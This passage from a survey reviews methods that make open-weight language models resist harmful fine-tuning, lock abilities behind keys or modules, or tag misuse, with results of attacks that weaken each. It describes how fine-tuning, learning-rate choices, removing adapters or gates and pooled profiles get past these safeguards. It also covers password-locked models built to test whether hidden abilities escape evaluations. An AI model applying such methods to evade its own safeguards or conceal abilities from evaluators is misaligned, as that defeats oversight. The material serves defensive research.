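In the first phase, Deng and colleagues minimise −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's score for that answer has size p, so the updates shrink as the model gets worse. Maximising the ordinary loss, −log p, makes training diverge because its gradient has size 1 − p, which is largest when the model is already failing.

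SOPHON is a method for making a pretrained model hard to fine-tune on a restricted task. In two experiments, the protected weights were a worse starting point for the restricted task than random ones. The first used an image classifier trained on ten easy classes of photographs, and the restricted task was CIFAR-10, a different set of ten classes. After 20 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, the unprotected model reached 84.8% accuracy and a network trained from scratch reached 62.7%. The protected model reached 15.2% at best, where guessing gives 10%. Its accuracy on the original task was 96.2%, down from 99.6%. The second experiment blocked an image generator from learning faces. The protected generator's error after fine-tuning was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

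A language model has far more skills to preserve. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) adapted SOPHON to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The resulting model scored between 23% and 27% on general knowledge, about the same as guessing. Their adaptation of MLAC scored between 36% and 49%, compared with 67% to 68% for the original model. Both methods were rivals to their own, TAR (tampering attack resistance), but they report extensive tuning.

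TAR begins with unlearning. A first round of training pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, which removes the knowledge but is easy to undo. The main training then makes the removal last, by repeating these steps 750 times:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, using simulated attacks drawn from a set of six.
2. At several points along the way, measure a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the simulated attack did not use.
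3. Compute the gradient of that loss at each of those points and average the results.
4. Compute the gradient of a second loss, which measures how well the original weights preserve ordinary skills.
5. Update the original weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients, and discard the copy.

In symbols, TAR looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}_{train}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{TR}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{retain}\,\mathcal{L}_{retain}(\theta)$$

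where a(θ) is the model after a simulated attack. The exact gradient of the first term would have to trace how every step of the attack depends on the original weights. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, so that a gradient computed at the attacked weights can serve for the original ones. The retain loss adds the usual prediction loss on ordinary text to the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those it had at the start.

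The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. MLAC raised the attacker's loss, but when Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply only in the first few steps of the simulated attack and stayed low at later ones, so an attacker could get past the defence by continuing to train. TAR instead maximises the entropy of the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text, which spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary. (Token Buncher, designed to resist reinforcement learning, lowers entropy.) With Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, an even spread gives a loss of ln 128,256, or about 11.8. In one 1,000-step attack on TAR's biology model, the loss on hazardous text never fell below 7, whereas an attack on a model with ordinary unlearning recovered the knowledge in fewer than 20 steps.

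### What TAR achieved and what it cost

The main test used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge and do not ask for hazardous information directly. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on the biology model and 24 each on the chemical and cyber models, normally for 500 steps. The attacks varied in optimiser, learning rate, batch size and data, and some used LoRA. In the table, RMU is an ordinary unlearning method, and the results after attack are averages over all attacks.

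| Percentage correct | Hazardous questions: undefended | RMU, before → after attack | TAR, before → after attack | General knowledge: undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

Guessing gives 25%, so TAR kept most of the hazardous knowledge out of reach of these attacks. It also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. The biology model lost 12.6 points, about 30% of the 42.3 points by which the original model beat guessing. A developer can reduce this loss by lowering λ_TR. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the biology model scored 62.5% on general knowledge and 39.9% on hazardous knowledge after attack.

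An average over attacks also overstates how well a safeguard protects a model, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates outside its training range. An earlier version failed against two-stage attacks that combined ordinary and hazardous text, which brought the biology score back to 58.7%. Adding a similar attack to the simulations reduced the score after such attacks to 29.7%, but this kind of repair only helps against attacks that someone has thought of before release.

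The published figures are corrected results. After outside re-testers reported weaknesses in the first version, the team found that the supposedly ordinary training text contained hazardous material and that a software error had made the test attacks present their data in orders already used during training. Once the team fixed both faults, the protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied between runs at 1,000.

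TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a refusal) succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Even before any tampering, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary model (31.4% against 14.7%), and its score on a test of conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Booster: one simulated step

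Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate only a single step of an attack. Their setting is a fine-tuning service, where customers may mix harmful examples into their data. If f is the loss on refusals to harmful requests and h the loss on harmful answers, Booster minimises

$$f(w)+\lambda\left(h(w)-h\Big(w-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\Big)\right)$$

The large bracket is the drop in harmful loss after one step of length α in the direction that lowers it fastest. For a small step, this drop is about α times the length of the gradient, so the penalty flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. If the penalty cuts the gradient's length from 2 to 0.5, the steps in plain gradient descent shrink in proportion, and each one lowers harmful loss by a sixteenth as much as before. Adam, a more common optimiser, rescales its steps to offset the smaller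 gradient, so each one lowers harmful loss by roughly a quarter as much as before.

A model protected with Booster starts with a lower loss on harmful data than an undefended one, but that loss then falls slowly during fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest were film reviews. The share of harmful answers was 33.7% without a defence and 8.3% with Booster. When 20% of the examples were harmful, the shares were 61.7% and 25.5%. More training weakened the protection. With 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful, the shares were 75.3% and 50.9%.

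Booster did worst on general instructions, the task most like what a chatbot customer might upload, where it lowered the share of harmful answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%. Training on that task ran for 100 epochs instead of 20, which may explain the difference, but a customer could ask for 100 epochs too. The step length α must also be chosen carefully, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of harmful answers from 8.3% to 72.4%. Booster needs fairly few resources. It roughly triples the time for safety training but adds none to later fine-tuning jobs, and it worked when the defender had as few as 50 harmful examples.

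Huang, Hu and colleagues regard the loss of effectiveness with more harmful data as a common weakness of defences that developers build in before fine-tuning. A later survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that these defences may also share limits against attackers who adapt to them.

### RepNoise: turning harmful activations into noise

RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, introduced, simulates no attack at all. They argue that fine-tuning restores harmful behaviour so easily because the activations in a model's middle layers still carry the information needed to produce it. Their loss has three parts:

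$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{harmless}+a\,\ell_{noise}-b\,\log\ell_{harmful}$$

The first part trains the model to give safe answers, and the last raises the loss on harmful ones. The middle part measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from random Gaussian noise at every layer, and training reduces that distance. The program leaves out the words of the question, which are the same for the harmful answer and the refusal, so that the model can still understand a dangerous request well enough to refuse it.

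The team attacked Llama-2-7b-chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 BeaverTails examples at three learning rates, then used a classifier to rate the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the protected model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. The protected model's MMLU score fell only from 46% to 45%. The defence and the attack used the same examples in this main test, but the defence worked nearly as well when they used separate examples.

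The protection did not extend far beyond that dataset. An attack with 100 examples from BeaverTails left the harmfulness score at 0.06, but 100 examples based on the prohibited requests that Qi and colleagues published in 2023 raised it to 0.74. Both sets consist of harmful questions with compliant answers. After the team trained the defence on 230 other examples from the second set, the score fell to 0.01. Defenders can evidently protect a model against data sources they know about, but attackers can use different ones.

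RepNoise was also hard to train. The strongest of the standard attacks broke the model when the defence's learning rate was doubled, when the defence ran for two epochs instead of one, and after one change of random seed. An attack with a higher learning rate and 10,000 examples defeated the best version, with a score of 0.74.

It is not certain why RepNoise works when it does. Rosati and colleagues trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the model's activations, and found significantly less information in a protected model than in the original. But that model used an earlier setting of the loss, and in a search over settings, a model with the same value scored 0.65 after a strong attack. With the setting used for the main results, the probes were only 0.003 less accurate than on the original model, which could be chance. The defence may therefore work by some means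 other than removing information. Depth does seem to matter, since freezing the first ten layers during defence training left no protection.

### Gradient Immunity: a gate on the training signal

During fine-tuning, the training program computes gradients backwards through the model's layers, starting from its output. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Booster's) places a gate after the last of the main layers. When the gate closes on a training example, it sets the gradient to zero, so the layers below learn nothing from that example. Closing the gate does not change the model's answers.

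To build the gate, the developer runs a set of harmful questions and answers through the model and records the activations, which are long lists of numbers, or vectors. The developer then finds the directions that these vectors use least. A fixed matrix W picks out the part of any vector h that lies in those directions, and the gate computes

$$r(h)=\frac{\lVert hW\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

If r(h) is at or below a threshold τ, the gate stops the example from driving learning. In three dimensions, for example, suppose all the harmful vectors lie in the plane of the first two axes. The vector (3, 4, 0) then has a ratio of 0, and the gate blocks it. The vector (3, 4, 12) has length 13 and a ratio of 12/13, so it passes. In the real models the differences are much smaller, with thresholds between 0.0004 and 0.005. The developer blocks all the harmful reference samples by setting τ to the highest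 ratio found among them, and fixes τ at release.

In the tested models, between 13 and 91 harmful examples were enough to leave no direction unused, so the team chose the least-used directions instead. The gate's capacity is still limited. In one test with 500 reference examples, a gate that blocked 95% of them let a little over 60% of safe examples pass.

The paper derives the gate from two added layers. The first multiplies h by the number s = hWhᵀ, which makes the gradient vanish when hW is zero, and the second divides by s to restore h. But by the chain rule, two layers that together return h unchanged also pass gradients back unchanged wherever s is above zero. The blocking in the experiments must therefore come from the explicit threshold rule for discarding gradients.

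The team fine-tuned two models on harmful examples from three test sets and measured how often they complied with harmful requests:

| Model and test set | Before fine-tuning | After, no defence | After, with gate | Safe inputs let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmBench | 5% | 29% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 7% | 79% |
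| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 4% | 37% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 3.5% | 69% |

Compliance did not change at all, but the experiment confirms only that the gate blocks the examples it was built to block. On JailbreakBench and HarmBench, the attack used the same 100 examples that the team had used to build the gate. On BeaverTails, the reference samples used to set the threshold also covered the attack data. If the gate blocks every example, the layers below receive no gradient and the model cannot learn. Harmful examples not used to build the gate tended to have lower ratios than safe ones, so some protection should extend to similar material, but the table does not measure how much.

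### What keeps the gate in place

Someone who holds the weights also chooses the training software and could run the model without the gate. Huang, Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a "partially protected open-weight" release, in which most weights are open but the provider has secured a small part by freezing it, encrypting it or entangling it with the rest. Their threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain that part, on the grounds that doing so takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning.

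The team tentatively proposes that a provider secure the gate through parameter fusion. The provider trains a single new block to imitate both the gate and the block that follows it, then releases only the fused block. Anyone who cut out the gate would be left with a block that expects its altered activations, and would have to repair the damage. The team describes this as a preliminary feasibility check with limited training data, and gives no figures for how much work removal would take. In the tested models the gate comes after the final block, so fusing it this way would also mean moving it. Until someone measures how much work removal takes, the results apply best to a provider who keeps control of the gate.

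The gate can also fail without being removed, because training changes the activations it measures. The team froze the gate's threshold and continued training Qwen3-14B on data unlike the reference set. At a low learning rate, almost nothing changed. At four times that rate, the gate still blocked all the harmful reference samples, but the share of safe inputs it let through fell from 79% to 59%. At thirty times the rate, it let everything through, including the harmful samples.

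### Different attackers, different budgets

The five designs were up against quite different opponents, which makes their headline results hard to compare:

| Design | What the attacker controls | Main attack budget | Attack data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPHON | All weights and training choices | 20 epochs, 5,000 steps | Same restricted task, separate examples |
| RepNoise | All weights and training choices | One epoch on up to 10,000 examples | Same dataset, often the same examples |
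| TAR | All weights, with limited computing power | 500 steps | Mostly familiar sources, one unseen source for biology |
| Booster | Only the uploaded data | 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | Same dataset, separate examples |
| Gradient Immunity | All weights except the gate | About 100 harmful examples, one GPU | Covered by the defender's samples |

TAR was tested against the widest range of attacks on a language model, and the paper reports the attacks that weakened it. SOPHON's results are the most dramatic, but they come from image models built for narrow tasks. Booster had the easiest conditions in one respect, because the provider sets the learning rate and an attacker can't change it. RepNoise, TAR and Gradient Immunity all weakened at some learning rates. In every experiment, the defender also had examples of the harm to be prevented, which is a reasonable assumption for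 a known hazard such as chemical weapons but much less so for harmful requests in general.

### How benign fine-tuning fared

Rosati and colleagues made "trainability" a formal requirement for RepNoise, meaning that a protected model should learn harmless tasks about as well and as quickly as an unprotected one. On five tasks that involve turning sentences into structured data, the two models' final scores were within 0.01 of each other. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, raised the protected model's harmfulness from 1.16 to 2.13 on a five-point scale, and the ordinary model's from 1.02 to 1.68. The paper counts this as a successful defence, although the protected model ended up more harmful than the ordinary one. Before any fine-tuning, the protected model also fully answered fewer safe questions that sound dangerous (71%, compared with 88% for the original).

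Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two TAR models on economics texts. The biology model's economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemistry model did similarly well. However, economics has little in common with biology, and the learning rate was low. Most of the attacks used one of two learning rates, and the economics fine-tuning used a tenth of the lower one. The team concedes that when TAR kept hazardous scores low after an attack, general ability was also low, and that honest users would have to keep restricted material out of their data. In that respect TAR behaves like a self-destructing model, and a laboratory adapting it for legitimate work in biology would be the most likely to trigger the loss of ability.

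Booster caused no visible harm on benign tasks. After fine-tuning on entirely clean film reviews, it reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for a model with ordinary safety training, which Huang, Hu and colleagues suspect had learned to refuse too much. SOPHON's stated goals include preserving performance on the original task, but not on new ones. One version of its loss blocks a single task, such as guessing race from photographs of faces, while another blocks every classification task on those photographs, including harmless ones.

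The main evidence on false triggers for Gradient Immunity is the 69% and 79% in the table, which mean that up to 31% of the safe examples in the hardest set would teach the model nothing. Huang, Zeng and colleagues also trained the models on Alpaca for four epochs, and 75% to 100% of safe inputs still passed the gate. However, the captions to those results indicate that the team readjusted the threshold during training, which a provider could not do after release. The team tracked how many examples passed the gate, but not whether the models got better at following instructions.

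## Experiments with abilities locked behind a key or a removable part

Self-destruction and anchoring apply the same restrictions to every user. A virologist who downloads TAR's biology model gets the same model as everyone else, with no approved way to restore the missing knowledge. A lock would let a developer give an ability to some people and withhold it from others. The experiments below differ in what the developer has to keep secret or under control, and in whether the lock still works once an outsider can train the model.

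### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest lock is a password in the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with this lock as a test for evaluators, not as a safeguard. Developers measure dangerous abilities before release, and a model that has an ability but doesn't show it could pass these evaluations. The team hid abilities to find out whether fine-tuning would bring them out.

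To lock a model, they fine-tuned it on two sets of answers to the same kinds of problem x:

$$D_{lock}=\{(x,\ y_{weak})\}\ \cup\ \{(pwd+x+pwd,\ y_{strong})\}$$

The locked model is trained to imitate a strong model's answers when the password appears before and after the problem, and a weak model's answers otherwise. For programming, the locked model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model that writes poor code. After training, the DeepSeek model wrote code about as badly as Pythia-1B unless the password was present.

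The team easily undid this lock by fine-tuning the locked models on good answers, without using the password. In tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Recovery also spread to subjects outside the training examples, even when the team had locked each subject with a different password.

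The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, recovered only part of the ability, however many answers the team used. Reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no examples, recovered most of the programming ability. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model's attempts were so poor that there was little to reward. A lock might therefore be harder to break if nobody outside the developer can demonstrate the ability, though such abilities are also the hardest for the developer to test.

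The lock might have been weak because the team added it by fine-tuning, which tends to make shallow changes. To test this, they trained tiny models from scratch in the locked state, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as many examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to harden their lock, so their results describe a weak version of the idea. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness that applies to any key in the prompt. The password is ordinary input, and the same weights handle requests with and without it, so fine-tuning only has to teach the model to respond as though the password were present. A password is also easy to share, and the provider can't tell who is typing it.

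### Locket: refusals attached for each customer

Locket, which He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, introduced, does without a password. The setting is commercial: a chatbot provider sells mathematics or database queries as paid extras. The team sets four requirements for a lock:

- It must refuse requests for locked features.
- It must leave the unlocked features as useful as before.
- It must withstand adversarial prompts and the sharing of credentials.
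- It must work with many features and many customers.

The provider knows from the login who the customer is, and attaches a LoRA adapter for each feature that customer hasn't paid for. Each adapter makes the model refuse requests for its feature. To train an adapter, a program first searches for the small change to the model's activations that is most likely to make it answer. It then trains the adapter so that the model refuses despite that change. A second loss term keeps the model's replies in general conversation close to those of the original model.

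Combining adapters caused a problem. Each one strengthens refusal, and several added together could make the model answer every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". Locket therefore limits the strength of the combined adapter in every layer:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \Delta W_i,\qquad \Delta W\leftarrow \Delta W\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau\,\max_i\lVert\Delta W_i\rVert}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}\right)$$

Here ΔWᵢ is the change to the layer's weights from adapter i, and the norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. If three adapters, each with norm 1, change the weights in the same direction, their sum has norm 3. With τ = 0.8, the program scales the sum down to a norm of 0.8.

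The scores below are for DeepSeek-7B-Math. A locked feature should score zero, and an unlocked one should match the first column. The scores for database queries and summaries measure word overlap with a reference answer, and the other two measure accuracy.

| Feature | Nothing locked | Mathematics locked | Mathematics, queries and summaries locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
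| Database queries | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

For comparison, the team trained password-locked models that refuse when the password is missing. These worked poorly with more than one locked feature. After the team locked both mathematics and database queries, the mathematics score was back at 0.35, so the first lock had almost no effect. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, locking mathematics alone cut the general knowledge score from 0.67 to 0.06.

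Locket's own false triggers were milder and came from overlap between features. MMLU contains mathematics questions, and when Locket locked MMLU and database queries on the Llama model, the mathematics score fell from 0.28 to 0.21. Locking more features caused more problems. With six locked, the DeepSeek model still answered 12% of history questions correctly. With seven locked, its score on philosophy, which was meant to stay available, fell from 0.49 to 0.34.

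The strongest adversarial prompts got past the mathematics lock 5% of the time with Locket and 95% of the time with the password version. The team counted any reply without a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as a success for the attacker, so these figures don't measure how many replies were correct.

Locket assumes that the customer sees only the model's answers. Its adapters add refusals, but the base model keeps every ability, so someone who held the weights could run the model without the adapters. He et al. accept that fine-tuning can reactivate locked features and exclude it from their threat model. Locket suits a provider that sells access to a model, but it was not tested for one that also sells fine-tuning.

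### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali and colleagues wanted some abilities to stay locked even after a model's weights are published. In their tiered language models, the key is a list of swaps. It exchanges attention heads, which carry information between words, with heads in other layers, and does the same with individual neurons. The swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values. Anyone can run the model as published, and someone with the key can rearrange its weights into a second model with extra abilities.

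A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When the team applied random swaps to 5% of the weights of Qwen-3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. Both arrangements have to work from the start, so training has two stages:

1. **Joint pre-training.** Both arrangements learn from the same public text. The movable weights receive gradients only from the keyed arrangement, while all the other weights receive gradients from both. The public arrangement can't adjust the movable weights to suit itself, so it learns to depend on the rest.
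2. **Private fine-tuning.** The program freezes everything except the movable weights and trains these on private data, in the keyed arrangement.

Changing the movable weights still disturbs the public model a little. The second stage therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{private}(\text{keyed model})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{public}^{\,before}\,\Vert\,p_{public}^{\,after}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the public model's predictions have moved since pre-training, and β sets how heavily to penalise that movement.

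The team trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. In the larger model, the keyed arrangement learned Spanish, while the public arrangement did not improve at it. In another test, the keyed arrangement learned to follow instructions and the public one did not. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled every fact in them with the key and none without it.

For the main attack, the team fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies and tested it on the other half. It learned the first half perfectly but got none of the held-out facts right, even after 100 epochs. A model that had never seen any of the biographies scored the same.

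The team contrasts this with how easily password-locked models can be unlocked, but the two tests aren't equivalent. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered skills, and practice on one programming problem helps with the next. The biographies are random facts, so learning one invented person's salary doesn't help a model predict another's. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't connect the public model to facts stored behind the key. It isn't evidence about locked skills, which an attacker could also teach the public model from new data. Testing those would mean checking whether a tiered model without its key learns Spanish faster than an ordinary model does, but the team attacked only the biographies.

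Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the correct swaps in the key. But a simple detector based on weight size picked out the movable weights with an F1 score of 54%, where 100% would mean finding all of them with no mistakes. This narrows the search but doesn't reveal the swaps. El Feghali and colleagues have no proof of security and didn't try a systematic search for the key.

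Training the keyed arrangement on every twentieth step adds about 5% to the computation for pre-training, and the 180-million-parameter model needed roughly 6% more steps to match an ordinary one on public text. Its key is about 6 kilobytes, which makes it easy to send to an approved laboratory but also easy to leak, and a single leak would permanently unlock every downloaded copy.

### Modules that a developer can delete

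If the developer deletes the weights that hold an ability, there is no key to leak. This requires the ability to be in one part of the model, but ordinary training spreads it throughout. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere (2026), describes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) that controls which parts of the model learn what during pre-training.

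Each layer of a GRAM model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive domain. The layer's output is a sum over the parts that are switched on:

$$h_{out}=E_{core}(h_{in})+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{in}),\qquad m_i\in\{0,1\}$$

Suppose a batch of training text comes from virology papers. The core and the virology module both process it, and training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time. The other modules are off and are not updated. On general text, training updates the core as usual and sometimes switches on a random module, so that the core works with or without it. To withhold virology knowledge, the developer sets the virology module's mᵢ to 0 or deletes the module before releasing the weights.

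Developers have to compromise on how often sensitive text updates the core. Blocking all such updates gives the cleanest separation, but the core then can't learn anything about language and science in general from virology papers. If every sensitive text updates the core, it learns virology too, so deleting the module removes little of that knowledge.

Data filtering is the natural baseline, with a separate model for each combination of domains the developer wants to offer. Roland and colleagues compare models by compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 in a domain means the model predicts text in that domain as well as an ordinary model did 80% of the way through training. The most detailed figures come from small models trained on children's stories, with four story topics standing in for sensitive domains. To test relearning, the team fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each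 withheld topic.

| Method | General stories | Withheld topics | Withheld topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratio of 0.77 is close to the 0.78 of the filtered models, which were trained without the withheld topics. Both ratios are high because children's stories resemble one another. GRAM matched the filtered models before and after relearning, to within the margin of error. The unlearned model recovered almost completely, which suggests that unlearning had hidden the material more than removed it.

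The results were similar with more realistic material. The team trained models of 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the separate domains. GRAM again came close to filtering, and fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from a withheld domain reversed most of the effect of unlearning. One GRAM run produced all five combinations the team wanted, whereas filtering took five runs. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, performance on the withheld domains fell further behind for both methods. Larger models learn more specialised knowledge, and general text is a poorer substitute for it.

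GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. If a developer labels only half of the sensitive text, filtering leaves the other half in the training data. In a test of this case, the compute ratio for withheld domains was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM, probably because once labelled papers have made a module good at virology, unlabelled virology papers mostly strengthen that module too. Since nobody can label a whole pre-training dataset perfectly, tolerance of missing labels may be GRAM's most practical advantage.

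The relearning attacks were small, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data would recover part of a withheld domain even from a filtered model. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models could help with a dangerous task. They also don't know whether the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Where a sensitive domain overlaps heavily with an ordinary one, as virology does with medicine, perhaps no method can separate them cleanly.

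### Privilege levels in one model

GRAM's switches are either on or off, but Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) use adjustable dials in *Capability-Gated Language Models*. They rewrite 84 weight matrices in Qwen3-1.7B as products, W ≈ BA, and order the components of each product. Each matrix has a dial that keeps only the first r components. With ten settings per dial, there are 10⁸⁴ possible configurations. After one round of training to help the model work at lower settings, a search program looks for a profile, a set of dial positions that suppresses one hazardous domain and leaves everything else intact. The provider then ties a profile to each customer's account.

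Suppose the provider has one profile that suppresses hazardous biology and another for hazardous chemistry, and a customer may have neither. The provider combines them by taking the lower setting on every dial. If c_b and c_ch are the two profiles and ∧ stands for this combination, then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{bio}(c_b\wedge c_{ch})\ \le\ \mathrm{acc}_{bio}(c_b)$$

as long as turning a dial down never improves the model's score on hazardous questions. The same goes for chemistry, so both limits survive. Strictly speaking, the assumption is false. In 383 of 2,016 measurements on single dials, a lower setting raised a score, by up to 4.3 percentage points. The damage was small in practice, though. On questions the search had not used, combining profiles never gave back more than 2.4 points of suppression, and none of these reversals was statistically significant.

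Usefulness doesn't combine in this way, because a profile can weaken the model's preference for the right answer without changing the answer it gives. Suppose the model favours the right answer to a harmless chemistry question over the next best by a margin of 1.0, and the biology and chemistry profiles each lower that margin by 0.6. With either profile alone, the margin is 0.4 and the model still answers correctly. With both, the margin is −0.2 and the model gives the wrong answer, a failure that testing each profile separately would miss.

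Vanagas and colleagues saw this happen on college questions in biology, chemistry and computer science. Of 92 questions that the model answered correctly under either profile alone, it got 3 wrong when both applied. This loss is small, but they also prove that two profiles that each leave accuracy unchanged can together make the model get every question wrong. A provider therefore has to test each combination it intends to use, and ten profiles allow 1,023 combinations.

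Pooling has the opposite effect, because a customer barred only from biology and one barred only from chemistry can answer each other's questions. In the dial model, pooling means taking the higher setting on every dial. When two profiles had different dials turned down, the result was exactly the unrestricted model.

The profiles were not very strong. The team searched for them on half of each test and measured them on the other half, where suppression of biology and chemistry shrank by at least half. The search found no usable profile for cybersecurity. Every candidate made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and the least damaging one did not lower scores on the new questions. Like Locket, the design assumes that customers can only send queries, and Vanagas and colleagues say it does not withstand changes to the weights.

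### Tags that mark misuse

A trigger tag adds a detectable mark to a model's output when someone uses the model for a particular kind of misuse, but it doesn't withhold any ability. A mail server could use the mark to recognise a phishing email, for example. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (Aremu, Baser and colleagues, 2026) tests two kinds of tag. One is added by the software as it chooses words, so it works only where a trusted party runs the model. The other is trained into the weights, and is the only kind that can be included in a downloaded model.

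The team gave each tagged model 100 requests for phishing emails and 100 for ordinary ones. They then fine-tuned the models on Dolly, the general instruction dataset from the 2023 experiments, and repeated the phishing requests. An explicit tag is a hidden marker in the text, and an implicit tag is a statistical pattern in the wording. These are the results for tags in the weights of Llama 3 8B.

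| Tag | Phishing detected | False alarms on ordinary emails | Phishing detected after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paladin-Base, explicit | 95% | 1% | 14% |
| Paladin-Base, implicit | 91% | 17% | 47% |
| Paladin-Pro, explicit | 76% | 0% | 60% |
| Paladin-Pro, implicit | 92% | 1% | 44% |
| LLM-Mark | 82% | 4% | 22% |

The last column gives the lowest detection rate among the fine-tuning settings that left the model usable, so a typical customer's run might do less damage. But the fine-tuning in this test was not meant to remove the tag, so a business that adapted the model to its own work could lose most of it without knowing it existed. Results on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 were similar, with detection after fine-tuning between 18% and 81%. Deliberate changes to the text or the weights often lowered detection further, in several cases to 0% or 1%.

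False alarms matter as much as missed phishing emails. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 emails written with the model are phishing. The implicit Paladin-Base tag would catch 91 of those 100 but also flag about 1,680 of the 9,900 legitimate emails, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false. Paladin-Pro's implicit tag would catch 92 and flag about 99 legitimate emails, few enough for an investigator to check. The team measured false alarms only before fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether their rate rises or falls as detection drops. Aremu and colleagues conclude that tags can supply evidence where the defender controls the channel, but are not a reliable security boundary once an attacker can alter the output or the weights.

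## Experiments with removing an ability outright

A locked ability is still available to someone, such as a paying customer or a laboratory that holds the key. Developers can instead try to remove the ability for everyone, by filtering the training data or editing the finished model. This kind of removal doesn't depend on a condition, so there is no trigger to go off by mistake, but honest users lose the ability too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that unlearning makes models safer but sacrifices some positive uses. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the unlearning method RMU along with its test questions, acknowledges that the losses may include defensive work.

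Removal also has to last. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for handling severe risks from advanced AI, sets the standard that restoring an ability should cost about as much as creating it, and adds that removal has so far "remained elusive technically". The cost of creating an ability could mean the cost of training a whole model from scratch, or only the cost of teaching a general model one more subject. The second is far smaller, so a safeguard can match it and still be cheap to undo.

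### Leaving the material out of training

In the strict sense that *Position* (2026), a paper on overuse of the term, defends, machine unlearning means producing a model equivalent to one trained on

$$R = D \setminus F$$

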